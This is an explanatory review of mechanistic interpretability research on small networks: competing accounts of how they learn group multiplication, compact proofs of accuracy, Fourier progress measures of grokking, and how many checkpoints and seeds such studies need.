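Each neuron i therefore amounts to three tables of 120 numbers: l_i for the left input, r_i for the right input, and u_i for the neuron's effect on each answer. The dispute is about the pattern in these tables and how the neurons combine.

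### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a square matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. S5 has seven of these. The sign representation is a single number, 1 or −1, depending on whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

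1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer.

On modular addition, where the matrices are rotations, this gives the Clock logits.

Most of the detailed evidence came from one network trained on S5. The traces for the sign and standard representations correlated with its logits at 0.509 and 0.767, and together they explained 84.8% of the logits' variance. The same two representations explained nearly all the variance of the input tables. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. The team then repeated the main measurements on seven groups and two architectures with four seeds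 each, and trained 50 seeds on S5 to see which representations the networks learned.

A rival account could explain the match with the logits equally well. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of objects that c and ab move to the same position, minus one. A network that counted these objects, without multiplying any matrices, would have exactly the same correlation with the logits.

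Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations with an error below 0.00000001. Their method appears to guarantee this precision, because they first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab). Recovering the matrices shows that the activations contain all the entries, but not that the network multiplied ρ(a) by ρ(b) to produce them. In the main network, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons tied to the standard representation.

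### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for S5 and S6 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave the object in position 5 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. For this subgroup, one coset contains all the permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 5.

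In this account, a neuron sorts each input by coset and checks whether the two inputs fit together. The product ab moves an object from position 1 to position 5 if b moves it from 1 to some middle position and a moves it from that same position to 5. Suppose a neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5. It takes the value of the position that a moves to 5 and subtracts the value of the position that b moves 1 to. If the two positions are the same, the result is zero. If b moves the object to position 2 but a moves position 1 to 5, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, and the neuron fires. This is evidence that the product does not move 1 to 5, so the neuron favours permutations that don't make that move. There are 25 such pairs of start and end positions, enough to identify every permutation in S5 by elimination.

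A neuron can miss a mismatch because ReLU turns negative results into zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect it. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that used cosets of other subgroups. Every network had at least two such neurons that tracked the permutation's sign.

Their main score measures how little a neuron's input table f varies within the cosets of a subgroup H:

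C_H(f) = (sum over cosets of the variance of f within each coset) / (variance of f over the whole group)

A score of 0 means that the table is constant on every coset. For each neuron, the researchers searched the group's subgroups (156 for S5) for the lowest score. If they had included the subgroup containing only the identity, every neuron would have scored 0, because that subgroup splits S5 into 120 cosets of one element each, and a single value has no variance. They must have left it out, since the median score in the training run they plotted starts near 1 and drops only as the network learns to generalise. Those early checkpoints act as a control, showing that the score can provide evidence against the claim.

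Across 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most scored far lower. The matrix account does not predict this, because a table built from matrix entries will usually vary within cosets.

The ablations were less informative. Removing neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, but this removed only about one neuron per network on average. Stricter thresholds were a better test. At one of these, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still answered every pair correctly, although many other networks failed.

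### A control that cannot use cosets

Stander and colleagues also altered their trained networks in ways that should break or preserve a coset circuit, and the results matched their predictions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on 128 training runs for addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

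| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

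Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both groups. The effects differed in size, but Wu and colleagues had trained their networks for fewer steps, so the networks had a higher loss before the interventions.

In both kinds of network, only the absolute values of the neurons' inputs affect the answer, which explains several of the results. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the network sums over its neurons. Reversing one sign changes the absolute values, but reversing both does not. Replacing ReLU with absolute value doubles the useful part of the signal and lowers the loss. Stander and colleagues had cited that drop in loss as evidence for cosets and against matrices, but it also occurs in networks that can't use cosets.

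The interventions could still have refuted the coset account, for example if reversing both signs had destroyed accuracy. A network that passes these tests supports the account only weakly, because networks without the algorithm pass too.

### The unifying account

Wu and colleagues found that in many S5 networks, the neurons in a circuit all use the same list of values, a regularity that both earlier teams had missed. Wu's team describes the circuit using a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange among themselves. The five evenly spaced points of the standard representation are one example.

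For that example, their formula reduces to a simple calculation. Let v be the shared list of five values, one for each position. Write b(m) for the position to which b moves an object from position m, and a⁻¹(n) for the position from which a moves an object to n. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer, the logit is:

logit(c) = −Σ_m ReLU[v(a⁻¹(c(m))) − v(b(m))]

For the right answer, c(m) = a(b(m)), so the two values in each bracket are equal and the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, at least one bracket compares two different positions. As m runs from 1 to 5, each side of the subtraction goes through all five positions once, so the five differences add up to zero. If the values in v are all different, some difference must be positive, so the wrong answer gets a penalty.

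This argument works only if every neuron uses the same list v. If each neuron had its own list, the differences might not add up to zero, and a wrong answer could receive no penalty. The coset account does not require a shared list, so it doesn't explain why the network is always right.

The new account also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Across their 50 seeds on S5, networks learned the standard representation more often than the sign-standard representation, which has the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors, while the smallest for sign-standard has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by this minimum size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. Wu and colleagues found this match after the frequencies were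 known, but the data came from another team's networks.

### Where the accounts agree and where they part

| Measurement | Result | Expected from matrices? | Expected from cosets? | Expected from ρ-sets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits correlate with the traces | 84.8% of variance in one network | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing information about the product from the hidden layer ruins accuracy | loss of 7.55 in one network | yes | yes | yes |
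| Each neuron's tables come from a single irreducible representation | nearly all neurons | yes | no | yes |
| Each neuron's input tables are constant on cosets | nearly all neurons | no | yes | yes |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar effects on the answers | average correlation of 0.81 | no clear prediction | yes | yes |
| Neurons in a circuit share one list of values and cover every pair | 55 of 100 networks | no | no | yes |

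All three accounts predict the correlation with the traces and the damage from removing information about the product, so neither result favors one account over the others. The matrix account does not predict that input tables are constant on cosets. The coset account does not predict that each neuron uses only one representation, which Stander and colleagues acknowledged they could not explain. Wu and colleagues proved that an input table with both properties must come from a ρ-set, so the two observations together already implied part of the third account.

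The two accounts still disagree about the middle step. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the ReLU layer would multiply larger matrices. The ρ-set formula shows how the layer can get the right answer by adding and comparing. The matrix account is therefore probably wrong about this step, although it identified the right representations.

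### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the coset and ρ-set explanations with compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof uses an explanation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy with less work than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. For the group networks, the program that computes the bound works as follows:

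1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, in the direction that would harm the right answer.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer those pairs correctly.

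The result is a valid lower bound even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation lowers the bound, possibly to zero, because the idealised network it produces has a small margin or is far from the real network.

The program needs less computation because the ρ-set circuit is symmetric. Changing a and b only reshuffles the penalties among the wrong answers, so the margin is the same for every pair and the program needs to check only one. For example, with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the smallest penalty for a wrong answer is always 2. For m neurons and a group of size |G|, the work grows as m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for running every pair.

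Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and computed bounds for all of them:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

For ρ-sets, the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks (at least 95% for 45 networks) and zero for most of the rest, a split that the average obscures. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. The matrix account doesn't explain the ReLU step, so there was no comparable calculation to try.

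When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they often found a reason. In some, the neurons did not share a single list of values, and in others some of the pairs of vectors were missing. These two faults affected 45 networks. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the bounds of the faulty networks averaged close to zero. The team looked for faults after seeing the bounds, so they may have searched the failures more carefully. Still, networks whose neurons did not share a list also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, and neither measurement depends on the bound.

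### Why a bound can fail when a fit looks good

In all 100 networks, the neurons matched single representations and were constant on cosets, the two properties that the earlier teams had measured. But 45 of the networks lacked the full ρ-set circuit, so the two earlier scores had a false positive rate of 100% as tests for that circuit.

One reason is that the scores describe neurons one at a time. A neuron's table can fit a pattern almost perfectly whether or not its values agree with those of other neurons. To compute a bound, the researcher has to specify how the neurons combine, and the program assumes the worst case for anything left unspecified.

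Another reason is the difference between typical and worst-case errors. Suppose each of 128 neurons differs slightly from the ideal and shifts a logit by 0.03 up or down. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.03 × √128 ≈ 0.34, well below a margin of 2. A guarantee based only on the size of each error has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 3.84. That exceeds the margin, so the bound on accuracy would be zero even though the network would almost always be right. Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of such patternless errors as a main obstacle to compact proofs.

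For this reason, a failed bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have formalised the coset account more pessimistically than necessary. The bound of zero shows that their formalised version is not specific enough to guarantee the network's accuracy. This is compatible with the direct measurements, which show that the networks do not ignore cosets.

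### Numerical integration in modular addition

Yip and colleagues similarly tested their explanation of the MLP in constant-attention networks, which double an angle by approximating an integral. Earlier work had established the doubling only by running the networks on every input.

In their account, each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. The neuron's phase determines where the curve is sampled, which gives the rectangle's height, and its weights determine the width. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, the curve stays close to the sampled height within a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible gaps bounds the error for all inputs, and the computation needed grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of input pairs.

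For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main network, the guaranteed limits on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70. The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the limits were roughly 11 to 16 times larger than the errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles are arranged, since an excess in one place can partly cancel a shortage nearby. The limits apply to the error in the integral and do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

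They also trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and the team calculated errors only for those 100. They contained 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 295 of these (82%) the actual errors were all below 0.1. For those 295, the median upper bound on the integration error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. The explanation therefore has good support in many of the networks, but the 82% excludes the 51 networks that did not pass the frequency check.

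Wu and colleagues suspect that some of their unexplained S5 networks do something similar, using an approximate integral instead of the full sum over pairs of vectors, but they did not test this.

### What a valid bound leaves open

The speedup so far is modest. Running all 14,400 pairs on S5 took only 2.20 seconds, and the ρ-set proof was about three times faster. The speedup should grow with the size of the group, but every new explanation needs its own program and its own mathematical argument. Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and the group networks have one hidden layer. Nobody in this line of work has shown that the method extends to a large language model, where patternless errors would accumulate over many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to replace worst-case guarantees with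 estimates of typical behaviour.

A valid bound also does not identify a single algorithm. It bounds accuracy, and running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. An explanation gains support when it yields a tight bound with little computation, but two explanations could both do that for the same network. In the standard S5 circuit, eliminating positions and rearranging a set of vectors with matrices describe the same idealised weights, so they would produce identical bounds.

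## Fourier measures of grokking: how many checkpoints are needed

A compact proof concerns a network at the end of training, but researchers can also calculate a metric at many checkpoints to watch an algorithm form. They call the metric a progress measure if it changes before test performance does. Grokking suits this approach because test performance improves only after a long delay.

The best-known Fourier measures of grokking are restricted loss and excluded loss. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defined them for modular addition. Both depend on the waves that the finished network uses. Choosing the waves this way affects what the two losses can show, as does the spacing of the checkpoints.

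### How to calculate the two losses

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 input pairs. Training lasted 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training set), with one step per epoch. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. Giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, and giving the right answer a probability near 1 produces a loss near zero.

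The calculation of restricted loss at a checkpoint has four steps:

1. Find the key frequencies by looking for strong waves in the finished network's weights from neurons to logits. The main network had five, at k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 possible.
2. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and use a Fourier transform to write its logits as a sum of waves in a and b.
3. Keep the constant term and the terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. These are products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), four for each frequency. Set all the others to zero.
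4. Rebuild the logits from what remains and calculate the loss.

To calculate excluded loss, the researcher removes the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training examples. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so the removal should have little effect on a network that has only memorised. A network that relies on the key frequencies should have a high loss.

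The main network finished with a test loss of 0.00000024, and keeping only the key frequencies reduced it to 0.00000007. In four networks trained with other random seeds, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing.

### Three phases in five runs

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
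|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, training loss hardly changes but excluded loss rises, so the network is giving the same training answers while relying increasingly on the waves. Test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution.

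The evidence for these phases comes from the main run and the four other seeds. All five networks had memorised their training examples by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. The paper does not state how many checkpoints its curves contain or how far apart they are.

Excluded loss can also be evidence against the claim. In a run without weight decay, the network never generalised and its excluded loss did not rise.

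*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that restricted loss on modular subtraction was much worse than the network's original loss. The network depended on some frequencies too weak to pass the threshold for key frequencies.

### Looking back from the finished network

Restricted loss is a retrospective measure. Researchers cannot calculate it during training because it uses frequencies they read from the finished network. For a prospective measure, they fix the definition, the threshold and the prediction before training new networks to test them.

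The start and end of a retrospective curve are largely determined in advance, because researchers choose the key frequencies for their large role in the final network, and those frequencies do little in a random initial one. If the network ends up solving the task with these frequencies, restricted loss must fall at some point during training, so the informative part of the curve is the timing of that fall.

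Even a smooth curve can be misleading if it tracks frequencies chosen for their final strength. If the strengths of 56 frequencies drift at random from zero, the five that end up strongest will, on average, have covered half the distance by the halfway point, because the expected path of a random walk to a known endpoint is a straight line. A plot of their history would show steady progress, although nothing at the halfway point favoured a further rise.

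Real training is not a random walk, and the ablations show that the final networks depend on their key frequencies. Still, a measure that doesn't single out those frequencies would provide better evidence of progress. Nanda and colleagues describe one that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn at each checkpoint and takes the highest excluded loss. They report that the curves were broadly similar but do not show them.

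The four additional seeds are a partial test on new runs. The researchers took the form of the measure from the main network, but they took each new network's three or four key frequencies from its own final weights. A stronger test would predict the final key frequencies from those that stand out earlier, for example at epoch 4,000. Another would use a fixed threshold to predict when a new network will generalise. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict that timing.

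Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, used measures that require no knowledge of the finished network. To compute one of these, the critical dimension, they group a checkpoint's final activations by correct answer and project them onto a smaller number of random dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time.

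In experiments on modular addition, permutations of five objects and a parity task, the activations improved gradually before test performance did. The measures assume nothing about the algorithm, so they apply to many tasks but can't identify which algorithm a network has learned.

### What the filter removes

Restricted loss does not identify a single algorithm either, since it cannot separate Clock from Pizza, the two methods of adding with circular embeddings. The filter replaces the extra factor in the Pizza's logits with its average, so the filtered logits of both methods have the same form:

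constant × cos(w(a + b − c))

The constant is smaller for the Pizza algorithm, but larger weights can compensate. A fall in restricted loss is therefore evidence that waves in a + b support the answers, whichever algorithm produced them.

A lookup table is another rival explanation. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, considered one that gives the right answer for every training pair and zero for every other pair. A filter that keeps all the waves in a + b, and only those, averages the table's outputs over all pairs with the same sum. If every sum has at least one training pair, the average always favours the right answer, so the filter makes the table 100% accurate by adding structure that the table lacked.

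Keeping only the key frequencies does not remove the problem. If n_c is the number of training pairs that add up to c, and the filter keeps only waves in a + b, the definitions give:

filtered logit(c) = (n_c / p²) × [1 + 2 Σ_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))]

This is the Clock's formula with slightly uneven weights, but it comes from a table that does no addition. Janati and colleagues also report that memorising controls could pass with only a few frequencies.

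The same effect could look like early progress in a real training run. At an early checkpoint of one of their networks, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.30%, but filtered accuracy over all pairs was 95.14%. A researcher who plotted only the filtered accuracy might conclude that the network had already learned to add.

Restricted loss is a harder test for a table to pass than filtered accuracy, because a low loss requires large logits. With about 34 training pairs for each sum and five frequencies, the filter shrinks the table's logit for the correct sum to about 3% of its original size. In the 2023 main run, restricted loss stayed high while the network memorised, which is evidence that the later fall was not just an effect of the filter. Applying the filter to a network that memorises throughout training would test this directly.

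### A test on four new runs

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested two kinds of progress measure on a different task. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and must decide whether both are even or both are odd. They used four runs that had clearly grokked (seeds 2, 4, 9 and 21).

They adapted restricted and excluded loss without using the finished networks. On a 48 by 48 grid of all input pairs, the correct answers form a checkerboard. If L[i, j] is the network's logit for the pair (i, j), the strength of the checkerboard in its outputs is:

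M = average over all 2,304 pairs of (−1)^(i+j) × L[i, j]

The restricted network outputs the average logit plus M on one colour of the board and the average logit minus M on the other. M is therefore the average amount by which the network's logit shifts towards the right answer, so any method that gets the answers right will raise it.

The second kind of measure follows 2022 work by Boaz Barak and colleagues. It tracks how far the weights have moved from their starting values and how much of the activity in the last hidden layer follows the checkerboard.

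Neither kind of measure gave useful warning. Restricted loss stayed near chance level and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The weights moved early and then stayed at about the same distance from their starting point. The checkerboard in the hidden layer appeared only around the time test loss fell.

The 50-epoch warning was very short compared with the plateau, since Lin and Wang had selected runs in which test accuracy rose at least 5,000 epochs after the network fit the training data. Only 105 of the 1,000 networks they trained met this and their other criteria, so the result applies to an unusual group of runs on one task and does not contradict the 2023 findings on addition. It does show that a progress measure can fail to give early warning on a new task, even when researchers know the rule and define the measure in advance.

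The network's response to weight decay changed earlier on the plateau. Lin and Wang restarted training from many points, altered weight decay for 500 epochs, and recorded how much sooner or later each copy generalised. From about 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% test accuracy, stronger weight decay consistently made the copies generalise sooner, and weaker weight decay delayed them.

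This could not have served as a live warning, because the researchers had to train the copies until they generalised. For one run, they trained 3,310 copies.

### What the spacing can show

Suppose that a researcher saves a checkpoint every D epochs. If a lasting change first appears at epoch t, it happened at some point in the D epochs before t. For two such changes, the true lag can differ from the observed lag by up to D in either direction:

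observed lag − D < true lag < observed lag + D

If both changes first appear at the same checkpoint, either could have come first. The order is certain to be visible only if the checkpoint spacing D is no larger than the true lag. Otherwise, it is visible only if a checkpoint falls between the two changes, which has probability lag/D.

For changes 50 epochs apart in a run of 10,000 epochs:

| Spacing in epochs | Number of checkpoints | Chance that the order is visible |
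|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 100% |
| 50 | 200 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 20 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% |

The number of checkpoints needed therefore depends on the lag. In the 2023 main run, circuit formation began about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. Eight checkpoints, 5,000 epochs apart, would be enough to show which came first, but not that the change between them was gradual.

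Lin and Wang measured test performance every 25 epochs during the plateau. If they recorded their progress measures at the same interval, the lag of about 50 epochs could be anywhere from 25 to 75. That is precise enough to show that restricted loss changed first and that it did not change thousands of epochs earlier.

These calculations assume that a change lasts. If a network fails for only d steps and then recovers, checkpoints spaced D steps apart, where D is greater than d, have a d/D chance of catching the failure. For example, checkpoints every 100 steps have a 6% chance of catching a six-step failure.

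### Failures between checkpoints

Janati and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 113 using Muon, a recent method for updating weights, and found that networks could briefly lose their accuracy after grokking and then recover it. They originally evaluated the networks every 100 steps. When they examined five runs more closely, they defined a failure as training and test accuracy both being below 90%.

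For the network with seed 0, evaluations every 100 steps placed the first failure at step 17,500, and a replay with denser checks placed it at step 17,494. For seed 4, the early failures were too brief for the original evaluations to detect, and a dense replay found the first at step 16,056.

In their later runs, the researchers checked training accuracy at every step. They measured test accuracy every 100 steps and whenever training accuracy fell below 90%. This scheme catches every joint failure of training and test accuracy, but it can miss a short drop in test accuracy alone.

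Saving the states on either side of a failing step also allowed them to find out which weights were responsible. They combined activations from one state with the readout (the final weights, which turn activations into logits) from the other:

| Seed 0 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations and readout from before the step | 95.49% |
| New activations, old readout | 96.39% |
| Old activations, new readout | 31.86% |
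| Activations and readout from after the step | 31.87% |

The change in the readout caused the failure, but a researcher whose last checkpoint before the failure was at step 17,200, about 300 steps earlier, might have blamed the activations. When Janati and colleagues paired the failed network's activations with the readout from that checkpoint, accuracy was only 14.05%.

### When two changes coincide

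A metric can jump at the same checkpoint as test performance by chance, though researchers sometimes cite this timing as evidence that the metric tracks an algorithm. Suppose a run has K equal intervals and two unrelated changes each fall in a random one. They fall in the same interval with probability 1/K, which is 5% for 20 intervals. If the researcher also counts neighbouring intervals as a match, the probability rises to (3K − 2)/K², or 14.5% for 20 intervals.

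Chance matches are more common when both changes tend to happen at a similar stage of training. If both always fall in the same quarter, only five of the 20 intervals are possible, and the probability of an exact match rises to 20%.

Repeating the match across independent runs soon makes chance an implausible explanation. If an exact match has a 5% probability of occurring by chance in each run, the probability of three in three runs is 1 in 8,000. This calculation assumes that the two changes are unrelated. If a third factor drives both, they can coincide in every run, no matter how many runs and checkpoints there are.

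Weight decay is an obvious candidate for a common cause of the changes seen in grokking. During the cleanup phase of the 2023 main run, test loss dropped, the weights shrank sharply and the network concentrated on fewer frequencies. Turning weight decay off prevented generalisation and stopped excluded loss from rising, as expected if weight decay causes both. To find out whether one change depends on another, a researcher has to block one while leaving the suspected common cause in place.

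### Why checkpoints do not replace runs

Checkpoints from one run share the same initial weights, the same training examples and most of their history. A thousand checkpoints can show precisely that restricted loss fell before test loss in that run, but they still provide only one example of that order. Janati and colleagues likewise treat checkpoints from a single run in their own data as dependent observations.

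Suppose that a researcher wants to estimate the average lag between two changes from n runs. The true lag varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and the spacing adds a timing error to each change. If each error is equally likely to take any value from 0 to D, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the average is:

√((σ² + D²/6) / n)

With σ = 2,000 epochs, D = 100 and five runs, the standard error is about 895 epochs. Saving a checkpoint every epoch instead of every 100 epochs reduces the error by less than one epoch. Training 20 networks instead of five halves it.

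Runs can easily differ by this much. Janati and colleagues trained five runs with AdamW, the more common optimiser, which the 2023 study also used, and the networks generalised between steps 4,000 and 11,700. That range is 77 times the interval between evaluations. The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary and how rare the outcome is.

### Coarse saving and dense replay

Saving every step of every run is wasteful, since most steps are far from any change. A cheaper design saves a few checkpoints across the whole run and returns to the important part later:

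1. Before training, write down the rule that will date each change. For example, test performance might change at the first of five consecutive evaluations at or above 95% accuracy. The metric needs its own threshold and a similar requirement that the change lasts.
2. Save the complete training state at wide intervals. Record a cheap quantity, such as training loss, at every step to catch brief failures.
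3. Apply the rules to the coarse checkpoints to find the interval that contains each change.
4. Restart from the checkpoint before each interval and save densely until the change is complete.
5. Check that the replay reproduces the next coarse checkpoint, then date the changes with the original rules.
6. Do the same for every seed and control network, including those in which the metric gave an unwelcome result.

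The rule used to date grokking can matter more than the spacing between checkpoints. Janati and colleagues used two rules in different parts of their study. One dated grokking to the first of five consecutive evaluations at or above 95%, and the other to the last of six. With evaluations every 100 steps, the two rules date the same event 500 steps apart. A researcher who chose between them after seeing the curves could reverse the reported order of two changes that were close together.

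Lin and Wang saved the complete training state: the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. Without all of these, a replay may diverge from the original run. Janati and colleagues had two older continuations with the same logged losses and accuracies at step 44,000, but the two had diverged by step 44,010. Their lowest test accuracies were 16.77% and 43.57%, and the surviving records were too incomplete to explain the difference.

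Saving only selected checkpoints greatly reduces storage. The one-layer network in that study has 226,048 weights, and AdamW stores two more numbers for each weight, so a full state takes about 2.7 megabytes. Saving all 40,000 steps of a run would take about 108 gigabytes. Saving every 500 steps, plus every step in two 500-step intervals, takes about 3 gigabytes.

The researcher should also choose a few other intervals at random in advance and replay those with closely spaced checkpoints. If the metric jumps just as often when test performance is steady, a jump near grokking is weak evidence that the metric is connected to grokking.

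## Grokking across many training runs: how many seeds are needed

Checkpoints from one training run show only what happened in that run, even if they are closely spaced. A network trained with another seed may learn later, learn a different algorithm or never learn. The number of runs needed depends on the claim and on how much the outcome varies between seeds.

Tiny networks take so little compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) did this with a small transformer and reported how often it grokked. The study mostly measures whether networks generalise, not which algorithm they use, but the same statistics apply to both questions.

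### A transformer with 11,856 weights

The network, Glimmer-1-Base, is a published language model with two layers and 16-dimensional embeddings. Its makers pretrained it on 500,000 tokens of web text, and it performs at chance on standard benchmarks. Ootani trained it further on modular arithmetic written as text, with a modulus of at most 10 so that every answer is a single digit.

A run counted as grokked if its accuracy on held-out problems ever reached 70%. In the runs that Ootani plots, this accuracy rose soon after training accuracy, so "grokked" here means little more than "generalised". Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the choice and order of the training problems.

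Ootani is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. Ootani discloses that AI agents and language models helped to write and run the experiments, analyse the results and draft the text. Ootani reports checking all the results and has published the code and the record for every seed.

### Three early stories

Ootani's early results suggested three striking effects:

- The network could not learn (a·b + c·d) mod 10. It failed in all ten runs when trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible problems.
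- Using a different number of processor threads appeared to change the share of runs that grokked from 95% to 55%.
- Training on a graphics processor (GPU) appeared to lower that share to 45%, compared with 95% on an ordinary processor (CPU).

The thread count and the device can matter because computers round after each addition. Both affect the order in which numbers are added, and a different order can change the last digits of the total.

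The second and third effects disappeared in larger experiments. Ootani trained the network on (a + b) mod 10 with 300 seeds, and 74 runs grokked with one thread and 81 with four. With 100 seeds on each device, 86 runs grokked on the CPU and 85 on the GPU.

Ootani refuted the first story by changing the training settings, so the paper is wrong to describe all three stories as single-run narratives that more seeds refuted. The first story already rested on ten failures out of ten. More seeds at the same settings might only have added failures, since they show only how often something happens at those settings. When Ootani changed the settings, the network learned the task reliably from 40% of the problems, and some runs also succeeded with a higher weight decay. The paper's description cannot be quite right for the thread and device effects either, since a rate of 95% has to come from several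 runs.

### The same seed with different rounding

The overall rates barely moved, but many individual seeds changed their outcome:

| Comparison | Grokked both times | Only the first time | Only the second time | Neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, then four (300 seeds) | 53 | 21 | 28 | 198 |
| CPU, then GPU (100 seeds) | 76 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Changing the thread count flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, and changing the device flipped it for 19 of 100. Seed 57, for example, reached 80% accuracy with one thread and 0% with four.

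Ootani regards the two flip rates, 16% and 19%, as similar, but they look less similar when compared with the rates expected if the seed had no influence. Those would be about 38% for threads (115 of 300) and about 25% for devices (25 of 100). Knowing a seed's first result therefore helps a good deal in predicting its result with another thread count, but much less in predicting its result on another device. The device flip rate is uncertain, because it ranges from 8% to 23% as the threshold for grokking moves between 60% and 80%.

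Training can greatly magnify tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained two copies of an image classifier that differed only in one initial weight, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, their accuracy differed by 10 percentage points. The two copies finished with nearly equal accuracy, but over many such runs, this one-bit change caused roughly as much variation in the final results as new initial weights or a new data order did.

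Reporting the seed is therefore not enough for others to reproduce a network. Ootani recommends fixing and reporting the thread count and device as well.

### What ten seeds can show

Ootani estimates that a rate from ten seeds is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction. The same method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 24% to 76% for the true rate after five successes in ten runs, and 72% to 100% after ten in ten. Ootani therefore treats differences of less than about 30 points between ten-seed rates as noise.

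Two cells of the study's own tables changed between a pilot and the full run. Both involve a modulus of 10 and training on 20% of the problems:

| Task | Pilot | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | 3 of 5 grokked | 4 of 10 grokked |
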